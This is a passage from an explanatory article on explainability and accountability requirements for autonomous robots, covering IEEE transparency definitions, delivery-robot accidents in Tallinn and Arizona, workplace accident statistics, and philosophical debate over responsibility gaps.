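# Explainability and accountability requirements for autonomous robots

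## What do explanation and accountability mean for a robot?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically, without a person choosing each action. Such robots carry takeaway food across university campuses, inspect mines and undersea pipes, and drive cars on public roads. When one hurts someone, those affected usually want to know why it moved as it did and who has to answer for the harm. Explainability and accountability requirements are the laws, standards and design practices that are supposed to let them find out. The two terms overlap in meaning, and writers in the field often use the same term for different things.

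### Sensing, deciding and acting

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors (cameras, radar, wheel counters) supply measurements. Software turns the measurements into an estimate of where the robot is and what is around it, a planner picks the next movement, and motors carry it out. The movement changes what the sensors register next, and the loop starts again, usually many times a second. An error can enter at any stage. A lens may be dirty, the software may mistake a person for a lamp post, the plan may leave too little room, or a wheel may slip. Explaining an accident largely means finding out which of these happened.

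*A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense, plan and act towards a goal without external control. The goal may come from a person. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* counts a robot as fully autonomous even if a human has sent it to fetch food, provided that the robot handles every action by itself. By that test, a delivery robot is autonomous even if a customer typed in the address.

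Robots have different degrees of autonomy. With remote control, a person watches a video feed and steers continuously, which *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) describes as a considerable burden on the operator. Under supervision, the operator sets objectives and the robot drives itself. In the version *Tele-Traversability* (2026) describes, the robot asks for human input only when it needs to. A fully autonomous robot completes its whole mission without intervention, though the 2019 paper adds that all robots need some human supervision.

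Engineers have proposed many scales for these degrees. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that none has been universally adopted, and that levels designed for one environment may not suit another. A single number can also hide what matters most after an accident. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with hospital robots, therefore recommends reporting what the robot can do separately from who sets its goals, approves risky actions, can override it and remains accountable. The advice also applies to a street robot, which might drive itself along the pavement and then hand control to a remote operator for a difficult crossing.

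### Hand-written and learned control

The deciding step can come from a programmer or from training, and the two leave different traces.

In hand-written control, people write explicit rules for the robot to follow. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant at the University of Hertfordshire that uses groups of high-level rules to control its movement, speech and lights. Researchers could check its decision-making with model checking, which searches a mathematical model of the software for states that break a stated requirement. If a robot like this does something odd, a good log can show which rule applied and which sensor reading triggered it.

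Learned control relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings that training adjusts. The most ambitious version is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) divides it into an encoder that extracts features from the images, a backbone (typically a large language model) that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the motor commands. All three parts are trained together. In the older approach, engineers designed object detection, task planning and movement separately, so a person could inspect the output between stages and read, for example, "pedestrian, two metres, behind". A jointly trained model need not produce any such readable output, so an engineer may replay the logged images and commands without finding a recorded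 reason for the robot's movements.

The trace still has some value. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) deals with models that issue a batch of movements at a time, and uses the term "execution-time opacity" for the problem that a plausible-looking sequence can run into a risky state when something disturbs the scene. It also found that the running history of images, body positions and actions gives useful estimates of task progress and current risk. These estimates can support a warning or a recovery, but they do not give the reason for the robot's actions.

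*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the choice between rule-based and learned methods as a compromise. Rule-based methods are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned methods typically scale better. Many robots mix the two. For example, one underwater vehicle in the report follows pipes using neural networks to interpret the sonar and more conventional software to manage the plan. A log from such a vehicle could show that it turned because it had detected a pipe, without showing why the network identified that patch of sonar as a pipe.

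### Transparency and explainability

Transparency appears in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, according to a count cited in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), but the guidelines define it vaguely and in different ways. The paper describes a draft standard from a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards. The group needed a precise definition because it wanted assessors to be able to test for graded levels of transparency.

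In the draft, transparency is the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of detail and in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder". Several gigabytes of sensor data would not be meaningful to an injured pedestrian, though they might be to an engineer. A reassuring but false reason would not meet the honesty requirement, even if the listener understood it perfectly.

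The draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". It is therefore the part of transparency that serves people without training.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* treats explainability as something a system can do and transparency as a quality that enables it, but notes that no definitions are universally accepted. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, describe a sequence in which relevant information is available (transparency), people can understand it (intelligibility), and the operator selects from it to give a particular audience an account (explanation). The IEEE definition has the advantage of including both honesty and the audience. But honesty is hard to judge from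 the outside, as a recent accident shows.

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle lights, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Anyone can follow this causal explanation, but only people with access to the robot's data can check whether it is correct and complete. The city transport company also alleges that the robot left the scene, while Starship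 says its telemetry (data that the robot sends back) shows the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. A board member of the transport company said that the police must establish what happened.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body must give an account of what happened to someone entitled to ask, and faces consequences if the account is inadequate. Williams and colleagues call this core idea "answerability" and find it in most of the competing definitions. Drawing on earlier work by Bovens and colleagues, they break it down into questions: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and by what mechanism.

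They start with why someone is held accountable, since the purpose tends to determine the mechanism, who asks for the account, and the standard. If the purpose is compensation, the mechanism is probably a civil court, the victim asks, and the standard may be negligence. If the purpose is to change the law, the mechanism is political and the voters ask. One robot accident can create several of these relations at once. An engineer might owe a manager an account of a software change, while the company owes the victim an account of the injury, and an account that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

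Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, come close to treating the robot itself as the accountable party. They describe a self-driving vehicle as the party that a stakeholder calls to account, and expect it to supply an explanation that helps people assign responsibility. A vehicle can supply that explanation, but it cannot pay damages or lose a career, so a person or an organisation has to bear the consequences.

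Moral responsibility concerns whether somebody deserves blame. The traditional test, which Williams and colleagues trace to Aristotle, is whether the person had control and knowledge. This test is seldom easy to apply in engineering, because many people contribute to a machine at different times. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine's behaviour causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. Accountability does not require blame, so a chief executive may have to answer for a fault she neither knew about nor could have caught.

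Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It can exist without blame or an explanation. Under strict product liability, for instance, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care.

Scholars disagree about whether several parties can share accountability. Omeiza and colleagues cite Mulgan's view that accountability, unlike responsibility, requires an explanation and cannot be shared, but Bovens and colleagues recognise a collective form that applies to an organisation as a whole. If one firm builds the robot, another writes its software and a third runs the fleet, Mulgan's view is more demanding because it requires a particular party to answer, not just the three as a group.

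### A delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian

In September 2023 a Starship delivery robot at Arizona State University "abruptly" changed direction and ran into a 73-year-old parking attendant, who fell, according to the police report that 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* describes. The robot started to drive off, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. A company employee asked for her details so that he could offer insurance information and promo codes for the delivery service. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the company also gave video from the robot to the police. The video provided data and the offer of insurance information pointed towards compensation, but neither explained why the robot reversed.

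She has since sued, alleging a spinal fracture among other injuries. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) lists her claims as strict product liability, negligence, and a claim against an unnamed remote operator who, she alleges, either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her path. No court ruling on these claims appears in the reports. The first allegation about the operator implies that the robot was driving itself under supervision, and the second that it was being driven remotely. Until someone establishes which it was, it is unclear whose decision needs explaining.

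Arizona law partly defines who is accountable for a robot. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, the business entity is normally the robot's operator, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws". The provision also requires a human agent who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over the device. This is weaker than the constant watching that press accounts of the case suggest, since an agent can be capable of monitoring a robot without actually doing so.

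Some invented variations on the accident separate the terms further.

Suppose the robot recorded everything. An engineer replays the log and finds that the rear camera was dirty and the software missed the woman. The engineer has transparency and could even explain the cause in plain words. But there is still no accountability, because the fleet company blames the software supplier, the supplier blames the cleaning schedule, and no rule obliges either company to answer the woman.

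Suppose the company pays within a week and nobody opens the log. Insurance makes this fairly easy, as the Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires at least $100,000 of general liability cover. The woman has her money and the company has met its liability, but nobody knows the cause, so the same fault may exist in every other robot on the campus.

Or suppose that a remote operator rings her to apologise. He was officially the human in charge, but he was watching several robots and the video reached him half a second before the impact. His apology may be sincere, but he had neither the knowledge nor the control that blame requires. If the inquiry goes no further than him, he is in what Elish (cited by Williams and colleagues) calls a "moral crumple zone", where he takes the blame for a failure he could barely have influenced.

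### Who may ask for an account

The IEEE draft lists five groups who need transparency: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and their expert witnesses. The questions in the table below apply the needs described by Winfield and colleagues to the delivery robot, with the court representing the lawyers and expert witnesses.

| Who asks | A typical question | What could answer it |
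|---|---|---|
| User | What is it doing, and what would it do if someone blocked its way? | A short answer in plain language |
| Bystander | Is that a robot, and is it recording me? | Clear identification, warnings, a notice about data |
| Certifier | Did the maker test it properly, and is it fit for this pavement? | Specifications and test evidence; at higher levels, source code and details of training data |
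| Investigator | What happened in the seconds before the impact? | Recorded events and, ideally, the robot's internal decisions |
| Court | Who breached which duty, and did that cause the injury? | Findings that experts can interpret, and records of how the company manages quality and ethical risk |

Omeiza and colleagues also count developers and insurers among those who need explanations. Developers want technical detail that would confuse a passenger. Investigators can have almost no evidence except the machine's records. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it.

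The questions that matter most to users can differ from those researchers expect. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written scenarios of household robots and collected 1,893 questions that they would want to ask. Participants gave the highest importance to questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct. "Why did you do that?", a central question in research on explainable robots, ranked second from last in average importance. Newcomers to robotics asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. However, participants were imagining robots at home, where the worst reported failures were about as serious as a broken plate, and someone whom a robot has just knocked down may well consider "why" the most important question.

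The groups also differ in their power to get an answer. Whoever gives an explanation chooses what information to include. Williams and colleagues contrast this with "reviewability", where the people asking can seek out what they need to assess the system themselves. Courts can get this information through duties of disclosure. A bystander usually has to rely on the police, an investigator or a lawsuit to get the robot's records.

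## Why are the demands on robots sharper than on other AI?

Many writers on robotics think that robots should meet stricter demands than other AI. Their case combines six claims. Robots cause physical harm that nobody can undo. They act too fast for a person to review each movement. Untrained and sometimes vulnerable people use them. Bystanders encounter them without having agreed to. An accident can have causes in the sensors, motors, network, software or maintenance. People also tend to credit robots with minds and feelings. All six claims are true of at least some robots, but most are also true of some software. Someone refused a loan by a computer program may also find it as hard to get a reason as the victim of a robot accident does.

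### Calo's three qualities and Balkin's reply

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) identifies three qualities that distinguish robots from the computers and networks lawyers already know. Embodiment means a robot can act directly on the world, and so can injure people or damage property. Emergence means it can behave in useful ways that nobody predicted. Calo prefers this word to "autonomy", which suggests the machine intends something. Social valence means people respond to a robot more as they would to a living thing than to a tool. These qualities reinforce one another, since a body that moves without prompting tends to seem alive.

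Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, accepts most of the problems that Calo describes but rejects the idea that a technology has essential qualities. He points out that thirty years earlier, people might have thought the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, which is no longer its main use. What stands out about a technology depends on how people use it and on the laws already in place when it arrives. Balkin therefore doesn't separate robots sharply from other AI. For both, he thinks the law has to divide rights and duties among human beings when a machine causes an injury or produces something valuable.

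If Calo is right, a legislature could reasonably write a law specifically for robots. On Balkin's view, such a law might focus on whatever seemed most striking about robots in the year it was passed.

### Harm that nobody can undo

American courts have long treated physical and financial harm differently. When early software crashed or lost data, judges spared its makers most of the cost by applying the economic loss doctrine, which limits claims for purely financial loss. But courts let lawsuits go ahead when faulty software physically injured someone. Congress later protected online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Calo concludes that Congress will find it hard to give robot makers similar immunity, because robots can injure people and the free speech arguments for protecting platforms barely apply.

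Balkin instead concludes from the same history that physical injury looks special to lawyers partly because judges and legislators chose to limit liability for other harms, which can be just as serious. Both writers mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010 or the automated trading behind such events, and Balkin notes that destabilising a securities market can be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone.

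Nearly every robot of any size can do permanent harm, but so can some software. A bank can reopen a loan application and compensate the applicant, while nobody can reverse a serious spinal injury. Yet someone who goes to prison partly because of a faulty risk score doesn't get the time back. The permanence of harm is therefore a good reason for strict demands on any system that can cause it, including software.

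Calo's distinction between informing and acting strengthens the case for sharper demands on robots. A lane-keeping system can warn the driver or push back against the steering wheel. The driver can ignore a false warning, but if the system controls the steering, its error can move the car before anyone has a chance to reject it.

### Speed, and the problem of stopping

Even a reliable robot makes too many movements for a supervisor to approve each one, so most of the checking has to happen in tests beforehand or from records afterwards. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. However, speed alone doesn't set robots apart from other AI, since automated trading is faster still.

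The demands on robots are sharper because interrupting some robots can injure people. An exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the trades, and a factory arm bolted to the floor can usually stop where it is. But a two-legged humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby.

Industry representatives raised this problem in November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. 胡 (2026), in *机器人出事故谁担责？* ("Who is responsible when a robot has an accident?"), quotes Zhu Haifeng, a senior manager at the testing company TÜV SÜD. Zhu said that machinery generally has an emergency stop button, but a humanoid may fall over if someone presses it. Running up to the robot to press the button also increases the danger, and many humanoids now have no such button.

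A remote stop would keep the person at a distance, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. The robot could sit or kneel before switching off, but that takes time and relies on motors and software that may have just failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent research trends included control systems able to cope with hardware failures and falls, and that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

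This matters for accountability because companies and regulators often point to a human who can intervene. If stopping the robot is dangerous, that person may only be able to choose between two accidents. Whoever put the robot into service should be able to explain in advance what "stop" does, how long it takes and how much clear space it needs.

The number of people exposed to this risk is still fairly small but growing fast. Rachman and colleagues put shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. About five million industrial robots are in use, most of them built for a single repetitive task.

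### Users and bystanders

Factories can reduce danger by training the operator and fencing off the machine, but neither measure works well in a home. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) predict in *Robot Accident Investigation* that accidents will be much more likely with what they call social robots, a broad group that includes care robots, smart toys and driverless cars. These robots work close to people, and their users may be children or frail adults with little training. Homes and streets are also untidy and constantly changing, whereas a factory can arrange the workspace to suit the robot.

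In the paper's hypothetical case, a care robot wanders aimlessly around a flat where an elderly woman has collapsed. It hasn't called for help, though that is one of its functions. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall, made matters worse or simply failed to notice, but they depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out. Even a willing manufacturer may not have the tools to investigate.

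Social robots can also do harm without touching anyone. Winfield and colleagues list deception (for example, a user coming to believe that the robot cares about her), over-trust, and loss of privacy or dignity. Chatbots can cause all of these harms too, and children and lonely people use them without training. Users' vulnerability is therefore a good reason to protect them from both robots and chatbots. With a robot, however, a misunderstanding can also end in a collision or a fall.

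Bystanders have even less say than users in whether they encounter a robot, because people can decline to use a product but can't easily avoid the pavement outside their home. The bus passengers hurt in Tallinn had no dealings with the delivery robot or its operator.

Other AI also affects people who haven't consented to it. People seldom agree to let police software assess their neighbourhood, and they may never learn that it has. A pedestrian can at least see a robot, so hidden software arguably calls for more disclosure in this respect. The bystander's particular difficulty is that she has no account or contract with the robot's company and may not know whom to ring, so the robot needs to carry clear identification.

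### Many possible causes

Accident law can make the better-informed party explain what happened. In the standard example, a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits somebody in the street. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The warehouse owner, who knows more about the accident, has to explain it. But the injured person must first show that the owner had exclusive control of the barrel.

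Calo applies this to a hospital where several robotic systems helped diagnose and treat a patient. The manufacturer and various programmers might each have had some control, and perhaps nobody had exclusive control of any one system. If a court strictly required exclusive control, the duty to explain would not shift to anyone, and the patient would lose the doctrine's help in the kind of case where she is least able to work out the cause herself.

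Software alone creates much of this difficulty. Balkin describes layers of hardware, protocols and programs that many people build and alter, with bugs that may appear only when the layers combine. Regular updates and a constant internet connection make it even harder to tell whose work caused an injury. He also expects people to claim credit when a machine's unpredictable behaviour produces something valuable, and to blame the unpredictability when it hurts somebody.

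Robots add physical causes to this list, such as a dirty lens or a worn joint, and these may have changed by the time an investigator arrives. Zhu told the Wuzhen conference that a traditional product might have a single control system, which is relatively easy to verify, while a robot combines complex hardware with AI from several makers and developers. At the same event, Nii Quaynor, an internet pioneer from Ghana, called for a clear division of responsibility among developers, manufacturers, operators and maintenance firms. 胡 reports that Quaynor said responsibility should not simply fall on the person closest to the robot. The term "moral crumple zone" describes this danger.

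One of the better arguments for extra demands on robots is that their failures can start in the sensors, the software or the motors. Software logs may be enough to reconstruct a bad credit decision, but reconstructing a collision also requires evidence of what the sensors detected and whether the motors carried out the program's commands.

### Machines that seem alive

People respond socially to very simple movement. Participants in early psychology experiments attributed social roles to shapes moving on a page. Calo cites research by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which participants didn't think humanlike robots were alive, but didn't treat them as objects either. In Iraq, one soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot.

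For accountability, the main worry is that people may blame the machine. Calo also describes Stanford research in which people who performed tasks through robots shared more of the blame for failure with the robot when it was more humanlike. Since a robot can't bear the consequences, this tendency could reduce the pressure on the people who can. Calo speculates that manufacturers and hospitals might negotiate over whether a surgical robot has a name or a gender, because this could influence whom patients sue.

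This claim is a weak way to separate robots from other AI. Balkin observes that programs may seem alive because they speak, and that people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. He also thinks people are seldom confused about what a robot is. They let it stand in for a person or an animal in certain ways, then treat it as an object again when that suits them. He calls this the "substitution effect", and it applies as readily to a talking program as to a robot.

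### The case for common rules

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*, argue that regulating algorithms, AI and robots separately is dangerous. They say concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability are "equivalent" and have the same origin, whatever the mix of hardware, software and data. They compare security robots with predictive policing software, which both use automated processing to identify threats and serve public safety, so the wish to understand them is the same.

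A security robot and a policing program raise similar problems when they judge someone to be a threat. If both learned from records of biased policing, either could unfairly single out the same people. Someone wrongly flagged by either system would want to know what data it used, how often it makes mistakes and how to challenge the result. A law that covered only the robot would leave the same faulty judgement unregulated in the policing program.

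An audit for bias is less useful for finding faults in how a robot senses and moves. Winfield and colleagues mention a shopping mall security robot that bruised a child's leg. The robot might have correctly judged that the child was no threat and still hit him because a sensor missed him or the robot couldn't brake in time. A bias audit wouldn't find either fault, so investigators would need the sensor readings and motor commands from the seconds before the collision. In predictive policing, by contrast, unfairness may show up only across thousands of decisions, and a perfect record of one decision might reveal nothing wrong.

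A law that depends on the word "robot" could also be hard to apply in practice, because makers and regulators could spend years arguing over which systems are robots. Balkin points to homes in which software controls the heating and locks the gates. Calo imagines a room with a projected figure that talks to visitors and orders takeaway food, and thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that the system acts on the world.

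Wachter and colleagues call for requirements that depend on the system and its context, including the risks to safety, fairness and privacy, rather than identical duties for every system. A single law of this kind could require that people be given reasons for important automated decisions about them and a way to challenge those decisions, and require a data recorder only where a system can injure somebody. This approach seems better because it keeps what is right in Calo's argument without assuming that a robot's decisions raise entirely new questions.

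### What the accident figures show

Accident figures ought to help in judging whether robots are dangerous enough to deserve stricter treatment, but the available counts mostly cover factory workers. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched injury claims in a similar way. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* analysed accidents in South Korea. For surgery, Winfield and colleagues cite a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration.

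| Source | Place and period | Count | Robots or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US workplaces, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 involved stationary robots |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 involved stationary robots, 23 mobile ones |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 injury claims | 937 involved fixed robots, 64 mobile ones |
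| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents that injured operators | More than 95% in manufacturing |
| Winfield and colleagues | US surgical robots, 2000–2013 | 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions reported | More than 1.75 million procedures |

Few workplace deaths involving robots have been recorded. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a worker died from a work-related injury every 99 minutes in 2023. At that rate, 41 deaths, the number Layne counted, occur in less than three days. At least 24 of Layne's cases happened during maintenance, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor, so they are better evidence about people entering a machine's workspace than about autonomous decisions. The Ohio study identified only 34 claims that involved autonomous or automatic robots, although it was unclear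 how the robot and the worker were interacting in about a fifth of the claims.

Ohio's yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate injury rates. The study also missed many self-employed people and most very large employers.

The surgical figures amount to about one reported death per 12,000 procedures. The robot didn't necessarily cause each of these deaths, since surgery has its own risks. Surgeons also largely control these machines themselves, so the figures are a poor guide to autonomous robots.

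Even the number of robot-related deaths depends on the counting method. Winfield and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne, who works there, found 41 over a longer period but believes the keyword search missed some cases. According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, injury records had no standard code for robots and little detail about how the accidents happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced an updated classification with its 2023 data, but NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), an overview page updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's count.

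Pedestrians, children and people at home are largely missing from these figures. Winfield and colleagues knew about the child in the shopping mall only from a newspaper report. The figures therefore can't show that the new robots are more dangerous than other AI, or that they are safe. For now, the case for stricter demands depends on how robots can cause harm, and the lack of data is a reason to require companies to report accidents.

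### Does a safer robot still owe an explanation?

One view is that a robot's decisions don't need to be explained if good evidence shows that it injures fewer people than humans doing the same job, as driverless car companies argue about their vehicles. People mainly want a machine not to hurt them, and if engineers could make its decisions easier to explain only by making it slightly worse at avoiding people, more people would be injured. On this view, a regulator should test the robot thoroughly, keep checking its record and make sure that victims receive compensation. Wachter and colleagues note that people often see interpretability as at odds with accuracy and efficiency. They also suggest that certification before use and audits of a system's inputs and outputs could provide accountability without full interpretability.

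Reducing injuries on average also doesn't settle what the company owes the people its robot does hurt. For instance, a robot could reduce injuries overall but put wheelchair users at greater risk because it is worse at detecting them, and the average would hide this. Finding the cause of one accident may also prevent others in robots that run the same software.

Aviation supports this second answer. Investigators examine air accidents to learn how to prevent more, and airlines also look into failures in which nobody was hurt. They continue to do so even though flying is already safer than driving. Winfield and colleagues argue that social robotics without accident investigation would be as irresponsible as aviation without it.

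The first answer is a convincing argument against requiring a robot to justify every movement in words, at least if that would make the robot less safe. It is a much weaker reason to leave an accident unexplained. A robot can record what happened without getting worse at its job, and nobody could have shown that it was safer without reliable accident records.

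## Who is responsible when a robot does harm that nobody chose?

Suppose the records show that a robot ran into someone because its software mistook her for a signpost. It may still be unclear whether anyone deserves blame. The programmers may have worked carefully, the owner may have followed the manual, and none of them chose the movement that hurt her. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years over whether such cases leave a responsibility gap and, if so, what to do about it.

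### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, a machine's operator is responsible for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if it fails despite proper use. Matthias argued that this works only if people can predict what the machine will do. When a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that neither the manufacturer nor the operator selected. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) quotes his conclusion that "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

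Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers trying to surrender, and asked who should stand trial for the war crime. The programmers could reply that they had warned the army about the machine's limits, and that an autonomous machine was bound to make choices they hadn't planned. The commander ordered the mission but didn't pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

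Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
2. Some robots act in ways that nobody controls or can foresee, because they learn or choose their own targets.
3. A robot can't itself deserve blame.
4. So when such a robot does harm in one of these ways, nobody deserves blame for it.
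5. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon unless someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
6. So it is wrong to wage war with robots of this kind.

Matthias and Sparrow share the reasoning that leads to line 4. The moral claim about war and the conclusion from it are Sparrow's.

The responsibility gap includes only accidents that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. Burton and colleagues point out that the knowledge condition doesn't excuse negligent ignorance. A company that never tests its robot in the dark, for example, can't plead ignorance when the robot hits someone at night.

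Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, thought that engineers could test a learned program much as they test other products. He expected more serious trouble from systems that keep learning after release, since nobody can predict the data they will learn from. But a neural network that stops learning before release can also surprise its makers, because on a busy street it will eventually encounter a scene that no test included.

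Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) explain in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* that a conviction under international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. After an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, the commander, the supervisors, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each point, perhaps truthfully, to their limited part in the decision and to the machine's unpredictability. Nobody could then be convicted of an act that would be a war crime if a soldier had committed it.

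### Who answers for sending the robot out?

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects premise 2, that nobody controls what the robot does. A commander may not control which target an autonomous weapon picks, but she controls whether it flies, and if she had kept it in the hangar, it would have killed nobody. Himmelreich argues that people can be responsible for what happens under their command even when something else makes the final choice.

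Sven Nyholm disputes the same premise on different grounds in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He thinks it is misleading to picture a military robot or a self-driving car as acting alone, because it usually works in partnership with people who are in charge. To find out who is responsible, he proposes asking who supervises the robot, who can stop it, who understands in general how it behaves, and who monitors and updates it. For a driverless taxi, the answers point to the company much more than to the passenger, who may only have typed in an address.

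The law already holds people liable for some harms they could not have predicted. Asaro gives the example of a tiger, whose keeper is liable for any damage it does if it escapes. He doubts that this comparison will settle the matter for robots, because an owner may not know how much a learning system can change after she switches it on. He also thinks justice requires that people understand the risk they are taking on and have some means of controlling it.

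Himmelreich and Nyholm show that there is nearly always someone whose decision exposed people to the robot, but it is less clear that this person deserves blame for everything that follows. A commander who launches a weapon she knows to be erratic has risked other people's lives and should answer for the result. But suppose a hospital buys a carefully tested delivery robot that injures fewer people than porters with trolleys do. If the robot then breaks a visitor's hip, buying it was still a reasonable decision. The hospital can still owe the visitor an explanation and compensation, but it is hard to say what the hospital did wrong.

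Daniel Tigard is less troubled by such cases. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Someone may be responsible for an action because it reflects badly on her character, because she owes others her reasons for it, or because they are entitled to sanction her, and these don't always go together. Tigard therefore disputes premise 1, at least if it means that control and knowledge decide every question about responsibility. People also lived with harm that nobody chose long before there were robots, such as dog bites, bridge collapses and committee decisions that none of the members wanted.

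This is a good reply to anyone who thinks robots have undermined morality, but knowing that the problem is old does not help the visitor with the broken hip. Robots could also make the problem more common, since thousands of them may run the same software.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the argument conflates several problems. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they object to treating responsibility as a single thing that is either present or missing, as line 4 does. The table below applies their four responsibility gaps to a delivery robot that knocks somebody down.

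| Gap | What is missing | In the delivery robot case | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame or punishment | Nobody intended or could have foreseen the collision | Clear duties to test and supervise, so that neglecting them is a fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to others and reflect on it | The engineers don't understand why the robot turned | Software that its own engineers can interpret |
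| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The city that licensed the robots doesn't know how they choose when to cross | Disclosure to the licensing authority, and inspections |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and want to prevent harm | Each company assumes that another one checks the cameras | Named roles and training |

A remedy can therefore serve one purpose while undermining another. Prosecuting an engineer, for example, might satisfy the wish for someone to blame but make other engineers less willing to explain their mistakes.

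The last gap in the table may be the hardest to close as more organisations become involved. Tóth, Caruana and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Dawn of the AI Robots* that accountability spreads from the user to designers, companies, governments and international bodies as robots make more of the decisions and the moral stakes rise. The people involved may work in different places, for different employers and even in different years. The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it can help suggest whom to include in an inquiry but doesn't show how often accountability gets lost.

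### Three gaps that begin in the design

Burton and colleagues, who combine systems engineering, ethics and law, trace the problem to the design stage. They describe three gaps, all caused by unpredictable surroundings, a complicated machine, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine.

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers want a robot to do and what they manage to specify. For example, designers want a self-driving car to obey the law and to keep traffic moving. If something blocks the lane, a human driver might cross a solid line to get round it. A car that never crosses a solid line could stop abruptly and cause a rear-end collision. Designers can't list every such case in advance.

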